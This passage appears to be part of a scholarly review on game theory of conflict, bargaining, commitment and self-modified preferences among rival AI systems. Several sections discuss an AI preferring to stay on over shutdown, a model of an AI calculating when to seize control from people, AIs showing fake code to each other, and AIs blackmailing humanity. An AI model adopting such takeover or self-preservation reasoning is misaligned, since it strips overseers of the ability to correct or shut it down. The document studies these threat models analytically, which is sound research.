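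In the middle row, A's chance falls to 50 percent and B sets the terms, so A expects 1.4 and attacks now. But if A could bind itself to fight in the second period unless it received nearly 0.6, B would rather give A that share than fight, and A could safely wait. A would remove its reason to attack now by making itself more willing to fight later. Fearon makes the general point about declining states, which usually can't make such a commitment, but an AI that can rewrite itself might be able to.

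An advantage in striking first can also make every deal unstable. Suppose A would win 75 percent of the time if it attacked first and 50 percent if B did. If fighting would also lose each side 10 percent of the prize's value, A needs at least 65 percent of the prize to be content with peace and B needs at least 40 percent, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. An advantage for defenders makes it easier to find a stable deal. Whether A and B could live in peace might therefore depend on whether it is easier to break into computers or to secure them.

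Some prizes also change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Computing power would also change the balance, because whatever A gives to B will make B better at planning, hacking and designing weapons. But Fearon adds that this leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden, large change in each side's chances of winning. A and B could trade processors in small numbers and adjust the terms as they went. Bargaining over a single factory that makes all the advanced chips would be much more dangerous.

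### People against AI, and AI against AI

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a war between people and AIs with roughly human-level power and argues that such a war is more likely than most because several of the usual causes of peace would be missing. Some of these reasons also apply to a war between two AIs.

People and AIs might disagree about who would win a war between them, since an AI's abilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a war. They might also interpret the same evidence very differently, and many people might refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. A and B would also have no past wars to learn from. But if similar companies built them by similar methods, they would probably reason more like each other than like people, and neither would be likely to assume that an AI was only a tool.

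Goldstein's argument about shifts in power applies to A and B almost unchanged. AIs get better as developers give them more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may speed up their own improvement. If B is about to make a sudden leap, A has the same reason to attack as in the two-period example. Self-modification can therefore cause a war even if it makes neither AI more aggressive. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over an AI's right to improve itself, because even a limited right would shift power somewhat. The two-period example suggests that this is too pessimistic, because a small shift still leaves room for a deal. The AIs could agree to improve slowly, as long as each could check how fast the other was improving.

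Goldstein also worries that once a war between people and AIs began, neither side would know where to stop. Human armies rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious places to draw a line, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Suppose both sides get 0.4 if they limit their attacks and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits its attacks, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. AIs might have no civilians or cities, so they and people might be unable to agree to spare each other's. But A and B would both have data centres, power supplies and backup copies, so they could agree to leave one another's backups alone. This cause of all-out war therefore seems much weaker between two AIs.

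A more pessimistic model comes from Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI earns a reward of 1 at every step until people switch it off, which has a fixed probability s of happening at each step. It can also take over, at a one-off cost K, and then keep earning the reward for ever. With a discount factor of γ, leaving people in control is worth

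1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

and taking over is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − K

If γ is 0.99 and s is 1 percent, leaving people in control is worth about 50.25 to the AI and taking over is worth 99 − K, so the AI takes over if K is less than about 48.75. People can work this out too, and if the AI would be no worse off taking over, they have reason to shut it down first. Saklakov therefore concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting.

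This condition also makes sense for A and B, with s as the chance that B destroys A at each step. But Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, which cannot be true of two equal rivals attacking each other. If A's attack could fail and leave it with nothing, A would need about a 51 percent chance of success before attacking was worthwhile, even if the attack used up no resources. If a deal cut the danger from B to 0.1 percent at each step, leaving B alone would be worth about 91, and A would need a 92 percent chance. Saklakov treats the danger as fixed, but two rivals could bargain over it. Saklakov offers no theorems about several AGIs and says only that they might work together against people or compete with one another.

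### Programs that read each other

Most of these failures happen because A cannot see something about B or cannot trust B to do something later. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AIs might be able to fight a destructive war before they are able to avoid one. The best-developed idea for avoiding war is that each AI could read the other's code. Salib also relied on this idea when suggesting that AIs could agree not to improve themselves.

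The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the basic idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma about a truce, both AIs strike if they can't see each other's code. Each has a 50 percent chance of final victory if both wait and 20 percent if both strike, while a lone attacker has a 51 percent chance and its victim 10 percent.

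Now suppose each AI submits a program that waits if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and strikes otherwise.

1. Each program reads the other, finds that they are identical and waits. Both AIs have a 50 percent chance.
2. If A had submitted a program that always strikes, B's program would have noticed the difference and struck too, leaving A with 20 percent.
3. Any other change by A would also make B strike, so A can do no better than 20 percent by departing from the agreed program.

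Neither AI can gain by changing its program, so the truce is stable even though the two AIs play only once and nobody enforces it. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

But visible code does not guarantee fair terms. Suppose A's program strikes half the time if B submits a particular program that always waits when facing A's. If B submits anything else, A's program strikes every time. On average, B has a 30 percent chance if it accepts these terms and at most 20 percent if it refuses. If B's program also strikes whenever A submits a different program, this unequal arrangement is as stable as the fair one. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support almost any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure on its own. Which of these outcomes A and B reach may depend on who commits first.

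Requiring an exact copy is also impractical, since a single extra space would start a war. B's program could instead run A's program to see what it does. But if A's program does the same, each waits for the other to finish and neither ever finishes. Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues solved this problem in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014). Their simplest program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

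Two such programs do not get stuck, each needing the other to go first, because of a theorem in logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let X be the statement that both programs wait.

1. If there is a proof of X, each program will find it, see that the other one waits, and wait as well. So if X has a proof, X is true.
2. The programs' system of logic is strong enough to prove step 1.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X.
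4. So X has a proof. Given enough time to search, both programs find it and wait.

The two programs can be written quite differently and still cooperate. Neither would wait when facing a program that always strikes, because there is no proof that such a program will wait.

LaVictoire and colleagues also designed a more cautious version, which cooperates only with programs that would punish a player who never cooperates. It takes advantage of a program that waits for everybody. In the truce example, this raises its chance from 50 to 51 percent and cuts the trusting AI's chance to 10 percent. An AI that expects to meet such programs therefore has reason to rewrite itself to retaliate, although it gains nothing by attacking the ones that would leave it alone.

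These results assume that each program can really read the other, which is a very strong assumption for today's AI systems. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that even developers cannot see what their AIs' utility functions are. These systems also consist of billions of numerical settings, not a short program in which B could look for a proof. A could also show B fake code, as Turchin and Denkenberger feared, or show it the real code and then run something else. Even if B inspected A's machines, A might have another copy elsewhere.

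A and B could avoid some of these difficulties by having a much simpler program enforce the deal. For instance, it could control the electricity to both halves of the data centre and cut off whichever AI attacked the other. A and B would have to understand the program and guard the switch, but they would not need to understand each other's minds. However, an attacker would lose only what it had placed under the program's control, so this arrangement would do little to stop an AI that kept most of its computers and weapons elsewhere.

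### Sharing one set of goals

A and B could go further and merge, either by adopting the same combined goals or by building a single successor, C, to take over everything they own. Merging would solve the problem of shifting power, because B could not grow stronger and break the deal if it were no longer a separate agent. It would also free the resources the two had been using to guard against each other. The prospect of competition would have led both AIs to change their final goals, but in a way that removed their reasons to fight.

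The details of the combined goals matter a great deal. Suppose each AI values computing power in direct proportion to how much it gets, and they agree to weight A's goal at 60 percent and B's at 40 percent because A is stronger. If x is the share that C devotes to A's goal, the obvious formula is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)

This is highest when x is 1, so C would devote everything to A's goal and B would get nothing. Miller and colleagues' allied paperclip maximizer ran into the same problem when its shared utility function led it to accept a world without paperclips. B should refuse the formula and could propose that C multiply the two shares instead:

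x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4

The formula's value is highest when x is 0.6, which gives each AI a share that matches its weight. The formula is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics for dividing the gains from a deal. The AIs could instead instruct C to keep the shares fixed, but then C could not trade one kind of resource for another when that would help both goals.

To make the change safely, A and B could build C together while both monitored the work, then transfer their resources in small steps so that neither would gain much by backing out partway. They could also design C to be easy to inspect, which they might not be able to do with themselves. But each would still have to make sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in C that would later make it serve one side.

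Salib's worry about successors would also apply, since C might not keep the goals that A and B had agreed on. If A thought C was only 50 percent likely to keep them, A would do better to divide the data centre with B and remain separate. Merging is therefore most useful to AIs that have already solved the alignment problem, while an ordinary treaty about shares might work much earlier.

### Making oneself hard to fight

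Even if A and B can neither read nor merge with each other, they may find competing too wasteful to continue. In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) considered how two agents that can redesign their own physical structure might behave in a conflict. An agent left alone would tend to organize itself compactly to save energy, but when facing a rival, each would make its structure and behaviour so complicated that the other had to waste resources observing and understanding it. Omohundro called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought it would give both sides a reason to look for a peaceful alternative.

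In the data centre example, suppose each AI has 50 units of computing power and spends 20 of them on disguising itself and seeing through the other's disguise. That leaves each with 30 units for its actual goal. If both stopped, each would have all 50. This waste is like the losses from war in Fearon's model, because avoiding it leaves more to share. But if A stopped and B continued, B could understand A while A could no longer understand B. So they would need a way to check that both had stopped, and the disguises would make that harder.

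Omohundro also thought that weaker agents might survive beside stronger ones, because it can be much easier to set a problem than to solve it. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but finding those primes from their product can take enormously longer. A weaker B might use problems like this to force A to use far more resources attacking than B uses defending itself. Omohundro's argument assumes that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that there are problems whose answers a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly, and nobody has proved this. Even if true, it shows only that some cases of these problems are hard, and B would need a quick way to produce hard ones. A also might not need to solve B's problems if it could cut off B's electricity.

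The self-modification Omohundro describes is defensive and takes nothing directly from a rival, but it makes agreements that depend on readable code harder to reach. If A scrambles its design so that B cannot plan an attack, B also cannot tell whether A means to keep a promise. A might get around this by making only one small part of itself readable, such as the program that controls the electricity. B would then have to judge whether that part controlled enough of A to make the agreement worth signing.

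## Whether choosing one's own preferences favours aggression

When B changed its preferences so that it minded war less, A lowered its demand, so B gained by becoming more willing to fight. There are other cases in which becoming tougher helps an AI, and also cases in which it gains by becoming milder. Game theorists have studied both for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and have a fairly clear account of when each occurs.

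Schelling pointed out in 1960 that an agent can gain by binding itself to a rule that sometimes makes it act against its own interests, because other agents adjust to the rule. Economists later modelled this idea in two ways.

In strategic delegation, one agent chooses what another agent will want. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two firms, each with an owner who cares only about profit and a manager who runs the business. The owners decide how to pay their managers, each manager learns how the other is paid, and then the managers compete. The paper showed that an owner who wants only profit will almost never tell the manager to maximize it. An AI that rewrites its goals is in the owner's position, because its present self decides what its later self will want, and only the later self has to deal with B.

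In models of the evolution of preferences, natural selection takes the place of an owner who chooses them. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered this approach in 1992. Agents act on the preferences they have, and the preferences that spread are those of the agents who do best in material terms. For example, people known for rejecting unfair offers lose something each time they reject one, but they may gain more because others make them fairer offers. Preferences can also spread when successful agents are imitated, so these models could apply to AIs that never edit themselves, if developers copy the ones that do well.

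### A market in which the rival backs off

Suppose that A and B sell computing time in the same market. Each decides how much to offer, and the price is 1 minus the total. Supplying the computing time costs them nothing. If A offers a and B offers b, A earns

a × (1 − a − b)

If B offers b, A earns most by offering half of what is left, (1 − b)/2, and the same reasoning applies to B. Each offer is the best response to the other only if both are 1/3. The price is then 1/3, and each AI earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

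Now suppose A visibly rewrites itself so that it values every unit it sells by an extra amount t, on top of the money. It behaves as if the price were higher than it is, and B adjusts. A offers (1 + 2t)/3, B offers (1 − t)/3, and the price is (1 − t)/3. Judged by the money it originally wanted, A earns

(1 + 2t)(1 − t) / 9

This is highest when t is 1/4. A then offers 1/2, B cuts its offer to 1/4, and the price falls to 1/4. A earns 1/8 and B earns 1/16.

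A could not have got this result by keeping its old goals and announcing that it would offer 1/2. If B offered only 1/4, an unmodified A would earn more by offering 3/8, and B would know that. A's taste for output makes its offer of 1/2 believable.

But B can rewrite itself too. If both choose their tastes at the same time, each settles on a t of 1/5. Both offer 2/5, the price falls to 1/5, and each earns 0.08, which is 28 percent less than before either changed. Neither would gain by giving up its taste alone. If A did so while B kept its own, A would earn about 0.071 and B about 0.124. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and only the customers benefit. Fershtman and Judd found the same loss of profit for the owners in their model, who reward managers for sales revenue instead of for each unit sold.

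Flooding a market isn't aggression in the sense of using force or threats. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, comes closer to aggression because it studies agents that care directly about how well their rivals do. Each agent values its own earnings plus its rival's earnings multiplied by a weight, and a negative weight means spite. In the computing market, the stable weight is −1/3, so each AI would give up one unit of its own earnings to make its rival lose more than three. Each earns about 0.094, again less than 0.111. Competition of this kind can therefore produce a real desire for the rival to do badly, even though both end up poorer.

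### A market in which the rival answers in kind

Suppose instead that A and B sell different services and compete by setting prices. The number of customers A attracts is

1 − A's price + half of B's price

and the same rule applies to B. Serving a customer again costs nothing. Unmodified, each AI charges 2/3 and earns 4/9, or about 0.444.

In this market, cutting prices is aggressive because it takes customers from the rival. Suppose A visibly rewrites itself to dislike high prices, as if each unit of price carried a penalty of 1/11. A cuts its price to about 0.618, and B responds by cutting its own to about 0.655. A then earns about 0.438, which is less than it earned before becoming more aggressive, and B earns about 0.428.

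If A instead gives itself a liking for high prices of the same strength, it charges about 0.715, and B raises its price to about 0.679. A earns about 0.446 and B about 0.461. If both make this change, each charges 8/11 and earns 56/121, or about 0.463, and neither would gain by changing back alone. An agreement to charge 1 would give each 0.5, so by visibly adopting this preference they get about a third of the way from 0.444 to 0.5.

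Fershtman and Judd likewise found that owners in a price war would pay their managers to keep sales low. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' version, the stable weight for each AI to place on its rival's earnings is +1/3, which is altruism, and each AI earns about 0.469. But AIs could become gentler towards one another in ways that harm everyone else. When both AIs adopt a preference for high prices, their customers pay about 9 percent more than before.

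### Substitutes and complements

In the market for computing time, when A offers more, the price falls. Each extra unit is then less worthwhile for B, so B offers less. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. Prices in the second market are strategic complements, meaning that when A raises or lowers its price, B wants to do the same. A preference for hurting B helps A if it makes B retreat, but harms A if it makes B hurt A in return.

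*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a general version of this for two-player games that meet certain conditions, including that each pair of preferences leads to only one stable outcome. When a larger action by one player makes the other do less (substitutes), evolution favours an inclination to do more of whatever harms the other player, or less of whatever helps. When a larger action makes the other player do more (complements), evolution favours an inclination to do more of whatever helps, or less of whatever harms. The paper calls an agent aggressive if it takes a larger action of any kind, so by this definition even an AI that raises its prices is aggressive.

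Their main example covers both markets. Each player's payoff is its own action multiplied by (1 − its own action − b times the other's action), and the taste that survives is

b² / (4 + 2b − b²)

Setting b to −1/2 gives the price market and a taste of 1/11. Setting it to 1, which is just outside the range they assume, gives the market for computing time and a taste of 1/5.

The rule complicates the argument that rivalry makes AIs arm themselves. In an arms race, B builds more weapons because A has built more, so weapons are strategic complements. Since B's weapons harm A, A would gain by making itself visibly less eager to arm. Turchin and Denkenberger are right that A might still have to build weapons in response to B's, but the pressure on its preferences would be towards restraint. This changes if A can build so many weapons that B stops trying to match them. Weapons are then strategic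 substitutes, and A gains by being visibly more eager to arm. The same is true when A and B divide a pool of machines and B stops wanting a machine once A has made clear that it will fight for it.

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) suggests that an AI would almost always have reason to change its preferences. It proves that in almost every game of a very broad class, and for almost every way of distorting an agent's preferences, some amount of the distortion benefits the agent, provided that others can see it. This is because a small distortion barely affects the quality of the agent's own choices but has a proportionately much larger effect on its rival. In the market for computing time, with a taste of 0.01, A loses about 0.000025 through its own misjudgment but gains about 0.0011 because B retreats.

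This strongly supports the premise that some change to itself would serve an AI's present goals, but it gives no general support to the premise that the best change is an aggressive one. The theorem allows the useful amount to be negative, and Heifetz and colleagues note that where a little altruism helps, a little spite does harm, and vice versa. The proof also assumes that agents can adjust their actions in small steps, so it does not cover a choice between attacking and not attacking, where a slight change in preferences may not affect what anyone does.

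The number of rivals matters too. Fershtman and Judd proved that as the number of firms grows without limit, owners go back to telling their managers to maximize profit, just as an owner with no rivals would. In the market for computing time, each AI adopts a taste of 0 if it is alone, 0.2 if it has one or two rivals, and about 0.09 if it has nine. When there are many rivals, an AI's change has less effect on each of them. Even so, the changes reduce each AI's earnings by a larger proportion when there are many AIs. With ten, each earns about 0.001 instead of the roughly 0.008 it would have earned if none had changed.

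This seems to conflict with Miller and colleagues' hyper-competitive environment, where they expect many AIs to give up nearly all of their original goals. But the AIs in their example meet in pairs every day, so each deals with a single partner that reads it closely. An AI's reason to change depends on how many others will respond to it, and a world with many AIs may still contain many encounters between just two of them.

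### Hawks and doves

The standard model of all-or-nothing fights is the Hawk–Dove game, which grew out of work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. They wanted to explain why animals of the same species so often settle disputes without serious injury. In the game, pairs of animals meet at random and compete for a prize. Hawks fight until they win or are injured. Doves make a display but retreat if their opponent attacks.

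Let the prize be worth 4, and let an injury cost the loser of a fight 10.

- When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages −3.
- When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0.
- When two doves meet, each has an even chance of the prize, which averages 2.

In a population of doves, a lone hawk gets 4 at every meeting while the doves get 2, so hawks spread. In a population of hawks, a lone dove gets 0 while the hawks get −3, so doves spread. If h is the share of hawks, the two types do equally well when

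4(1 − h) − 3h = 2(1 − h)

which gives an h of 40 percent. More generally, the share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of an injury, up to a maximum of 100 percent.

| Cost of an injury (prize worth 4) | Share of hawks | Meetings that become fights | Average result per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 100% | 100% | 0 or more |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
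| 20 | 20% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |

A population of only doves would average 2 however severe the injuries from fighting were, so the hawks make the population as a whole worse off in every row with some doves. More destructive fighting leads to fewer hawks and less total damage. The model predicts that few AIs would be aggressive if a war between them would destroy most of what they were fighting over, and that many more would be if they could restore themselves from backups after losing a fight.

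Miller and colleagues' example of "Aggressive" and "Passive" AIs has the same structure as this game, but without numbers, and also ends with some AIs of each type. In that case, competition would make some AIs more aggressive and give others a reason to stay passive.

A third possible type of AI behaves like a dove unless its opponent attacks, and then fights like a hawk. With the prize at 4 and the injury at 10, each AI averages 2 in a population made up entirely of this type, while an invading hawk gets −3, so readiness to retaliate stops hawks from spreading. But doves do equally well in such a population, so they can become more common by chance. Hawks can invade once doves make up more than about 71 percent of the population.

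### If rivals cannot see the change, or ignore it

The results in the two markets depend on B knowing A's new preferences. If B cannot see A's taste of 1/4 for selling computing time, B keeps offering 1/3. A then offers too much, the price falls to 5/24, and A earns about 0.095 instead of the 0.111 it could have earned. A hidden taste for aggression therefore only hurts A. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that when nobody can observe preferences, evolution leads back to the outcomes that ordinary self-interest would have produced.

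The effect weakens gradually as agents see each other's preferences less often. A formula from Heifetz and colleagues gives a taste for output of 0.2 if agents see each other's preferences in every meeting, about 0.105 if they do so in half, and about 0.022 if they do so in one out of ten. They also found that agents able to misrepresent themselves, at some loss to themselves, end up looking more extreme than they are, and that the easier it is to pretend, the weaker their real dispositions become. The economist Robert Frank has argued that human emotions are believable because people find signs such as blushing hard to control. An AI might have no such signs, in which case it could easily look fierce and B would have little reason to believe it.

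A result from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) suggests that AIs able to read one another perfectly would not be the most aggressive. The result covers games with a limited number of possible actions, in which agents can have any preferences. When those preferences are fully visible, only efficient outcomes can be stable. An outcome is efficient if no other would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

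The argument relies on what theorists call a secret handshake. Suppose every AI in a population has the taste of 1/5 and earns 0.08 in the market for computing time. A new type appears that offers 2/5 when it meets one of them, so it also earns 0.08. When it recognizes its own kind, it offers only 1/4, and both earn 0.125. The new type never earns less than the old one and earns more when it meets its own kind, so it spreads. This resembles program equilibrium, except that the cooperative program arises through selection rather than design.

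A glimpse of another agent's preferences must be accurate to have this effect. The 2007 result holds even if agents see each other's preferences very rarely, as long as what they see is fully accurate. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, then however often agents receive it, every strict Nash equilibrium (where any player who changed course alone would do worse) remains stable. For A and B, one thorough inspection of each other's code might therefore matter more than years of guessing from behaviour.

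B might also see A's preferences and ignore them. If B commits to offering 1/3 whatever A's preferences are, A gains nothing from its taste for output and would do better to remove it. When DiGiovanni and colleagues added agents that make such commitments to their model, spite and altruism could still survive, but so could plain self-interest, and evolution no longer favoured any one of them. If working out a best response used even a tiny amount of resources, the only stable strategy was to take the ordinary self-interested action without considering the other player.

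Such stubbornness works best when conditions never change. Fershtman and Judd similarly noted that owners who knew what demand would be could order a manager to produce a fixed amount. When owners are unsure, they want a manager who can react to events, and a rival can influence any manager who reacts. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two different games. Once a separate rule for each game used up enough resources, the agents settled on a single attitude to their rivals in both. In one experiment, agents split their time equally between a game that rewarded spite and one that rewarded altruism just as strongly, and they became somewhat altruistic. An AI that faces many kinds of contest may likewise find one general temperament more practical than a different one for every rival, and that temperament need not be hostile.

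Agents may also choose whom they deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models agents whose preferences affect both who their partners are and how they behave once matched. In this model, neither selfish preferences nor preferences for efficient outcomes always prevail. Aggressive AIs therefore might not run out of partners, although partner choice gives an AI another reason to care about how it looks to others.

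### The race to commit first

So far A and B have changed themselves at the same time. Suppose instead that A changes first in the market for computing time, and B then rewrites itself. A's best choice is a taste of 1/3, and B's best reply is 1/6. A earns about 0.083 and B about 0.056. Each would have earned 0.111 if neither had changed, but if one of them is going to change, each would rather be first. In the market with prices, neither AI has this reason to hurry, because an AI that softens alone gains less than its rival does.

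Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that this kind of haste could be disastrous. His warning concerned agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, and so do not care whether someone else's bad behaviour created their situation. If such an agent finds that B has already committed to a threat, it takes the threat as given and gives way when that is the better option. B therefore benefits from committing to its threats early.

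In this position, A has a reason to stop thinking. If it thinks for another hour, it might find a flaw in the commitment it plans to make, but it might also learn that B has already committed itself, and then A would have to give in. A may therefore prefer to bind itself while it knows nothing about B. B may reason the same way, in which case both would make permanent decisions with less information than they could easily have had.

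In the Hawk–Dove game, suppose A can bind itself to fight for a prize worth 4 without knowing whether B has done the same, and that an injury again costs the loser 10. A expects to gain by committing if it thinks the chance that B has already committed is below 40 percent. If both AIs think this about each other, both commit and each loses 3 on average. Both AIs also lost out in the $100 split when they each insisted on $80, but they lost only the money.

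Commitments meant purely for protection can also trigger each other. Suppose A, to discourage threats, connects the shared data centre to a device that will destroy everything if B ever sets up a threat against A. If B learns of the device in time, it makes no threats. But if B switches on an identical device at the same moment, each device counts as a threat that the other is built to punish, so both go off, even though neither AI wanted a war or had made any demand. Turchin and Denkenberger regard a threat to an opponent's existence as the most powerful way to change its will, and they list an AI that blackmails humanity with a global catastrophe among the risks. More destructive threats work better when the opponent sees them in time, but they also do more damage when two AIs make them at once.

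*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post, argued that artificial superintelligences could avoid this because an agent could resist pressure from another by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. The author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the narrower claim that the proposal might stop a small clash from becoming a disaster if the two sides' commitments overlap only slightly, as when A insists on 52 percent of something and B on 50.

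A waiting period could also help. A and B might agree that a commitment becomes binding only a day after it is announced, and that each can withdraw its own after seeing the other's. Both would then have time to disconnect their devices. They might still compete over who withdraws last, and they would have to make this agreement before either had committed itself to anything else. Intelligence alone does not remove the incentive to go first. Letting each AI make its commitments depend on the other's would remove it, but that again requires each to read the other accurately.

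### Which way each condition pushes

The table is based on the assumption that an AI changes its preferences only when this serves its existing goals, or that selection favours the AIs that do best by their original standards.

| Condition | Change it favours |
|---|---|
| There is no rival to influence | None |
| The rival sees A's preferences and backs off when A pushes harder | More aggressive |
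| The rival sees A's preferences and answers in kind | Gentler |
| Losing a fight costs no more than the prize is worth | More aggressive, for every AI |
| Losing a fight costs much more than the prize is worth | More aggressive for a few AIs, passive for most |
| AIs can adopt a policy of fighting only when attacked | Readiness to retaliate, without starting fights |
| Rivals cannot see A's preferences, or have bound themselves to ignore them | None |
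| AIs can read each other fully and adopt any preferences at all | Towards efficient cooperation, unless recognizing one's own kind uses up too many resources |
| A can bind itself before a rival that will notice and give way | More aggressive, and sooner |
| Both may bind themselves before either can see what the other has done | More aggressive if each thinks the other is unlikely to have committed; otherwise, waiting |

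## Whether AIs are the kind of agents the argument assumes

Acquiring a taste for revenge makes sense for an AI only if it cares about something the revenge will protect and keeps caring long enough to benefit. If A answers one request and stops, with no interest in what happens next, it has no use for a reputation for toughness or a larger share of next year's computing power. The arguments so far are mostly about an AI whose goals last, extend well beyond its current task and guide its plans over long periods, but AIs won't necessarily be like that.

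One of Omohundro's examples was a chess computer that would gather resources and protect itself solely to play better chess. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project in Utrecht, objected that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the game. The program can consider only the moves and positions in the search space its designers define, which doesn't include stealing computers. But the post concedes that a program whose options extend beyond the game could well find the tactics Omohundro described. Many current AI systems have such options, because developers now connect language models to software that lets them plan and act on a computer.

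Still, a system can take many kinds of action without having long-term goals. A language model that sorts out a company's accounts may use dozens of programs and have no goal that lasts beyond the job. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* discusses Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", in which very capable AI takes the form of many systems that each perform a limited task. Then A and B might be bundles of services, and the rivals would be the companies that ran them.

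### The danger of becoming a maximizer

Omohundro expected AIs to turn themselves into consistent maximizers even if nobody built them that way, because rivals can drain the resources of an inconsistent agent. *AI prediction case study 5*, part of an Oxford study of famous predictions about AI, splits this prediction into a weak claim, that an AI could develop such drives, and a strong one, that it very probably would. It finds the weak claim nearly certain. The strong claim needs several further assumptions, including that an agent would see becoming a maximizer as an improvement.

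An AI might see becoming a strict maximizer as dangerous. A strict maximizer is "totalitarian", in the case study's word, because it sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. Suppose A wants to discover drugs and to deal honestly with others, and has never had to put a number on either goal. To become a maximizer, it has to combine the two in one formula. Adding them up with fixed weights could make A give up honesty entirely, just as fixed weights would have left B with nothing when A and B merged their goals. A more careful formula would avoid this, but A would have to know which one captured what it cared about. If A understood itself poorly, it might reasonably decide that the change was too risky, especially as its later self would go on improving and might never restore what it had lost.

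Bostrom also pointed out that the gain might be small. People rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly, even though they buy extended warranties they don't need.

Rivals strengthen the pressure to become consistent, but the case study also describes groups whose members all agree not to become strict maximizers, to hold the group together. An agent might well prefer a partner with vague scruples to one that would betray it for a 0.1% gain. The need for allies may therefore give an AI a reason to stay as it is.

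The case study uses people to test the strong claim. If an AI could have any motivation a human has, people should show the same drives, yet many avoid self-improvement or reject powerful careers. A reader objected that people have short lives and find learning slow and expensive, and that almost any AI would escape those limits. This objection is fair about learning but less convincing about people who could easily have had power and didn't want it.

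*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that having several values is a strength. They keep a mind balanced and adaptable in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to reduce them to one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI could see that a more ruthless version of itself would win more computing power and still not want to become it.

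Having many values makes A safer for its neighbours only if some of those values concern them. An AI that wanted only drugs, proofs and symphonies would have several values but no concern for its neighbours. Turchin and Denkenberger's argument about war also still applies, since an AI with many values may have to put most of them aside for a time if B is about to destroy it.

### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

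The best-known mathematical case that AIs would seek power avoids assuming any particular goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, brings together results that he and four colleagues first published in 2021. They model the world as a finite set of states. An action moves the agent from one state to another, each state gives it a reward, and it discounts future rewards by γ. A state has more power if an agent starting there can do better, on average, across the goals it might have:

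Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards the agent can get later. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an AI can either switch itself off permanently, or stay on and then settle permanently into one of two other states. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Being off is worth 0.5 on average, while staying on is worth about 0.67 because the AI can pick the better of two states. If the AI is patient enough to ignore the moment before it settles, each of the three final states is equally likely to be its favourite, so staying on is best for two thirds of the goals it might have. If staying on offers ten states instead of two,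 it is worth about 0.91 on average and is best for ten in every eleven goals.

The theorems apply to any set of rewards, not only evenly spread random ones. They compare the different ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. If the options open from one state include a copy of the options open from another, at least as many shufflings give the first state more power as give it less. By a related theorem, if two actions lead into separate regions and one region contains a copy of the other, entering the larger region is optimal at least as often as entering the smaller. Being switched off is the smallest region possible, so most shufflings favour staying on. Turner later extended the results from perfect planners to a wide range of decision procedures that a designer can aim at different targets, as many training methods allow. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings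 that lead the system to seek it.

The model covers neither self-modification nor rivalry, because the agent's goals never change and only one agent makes choices. Turner and his colleagues conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they did not prove it. The model fits commitment particularly badly. In the data centre example, A gained by taking away its later self's option to settle for 20 units. The theorems support keeping options open because nothing in the model reacts to the options A has, but once B reacts to them, A may want fewer.

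Thorstad has three objections to using the theorems as a warning about AI in general. One is that they concern power in a narrower sense than conquest. An agent with more power in this sense is better able to pursue its goals, such as saving the whales, but it would not necessarily need to dominate anybody.

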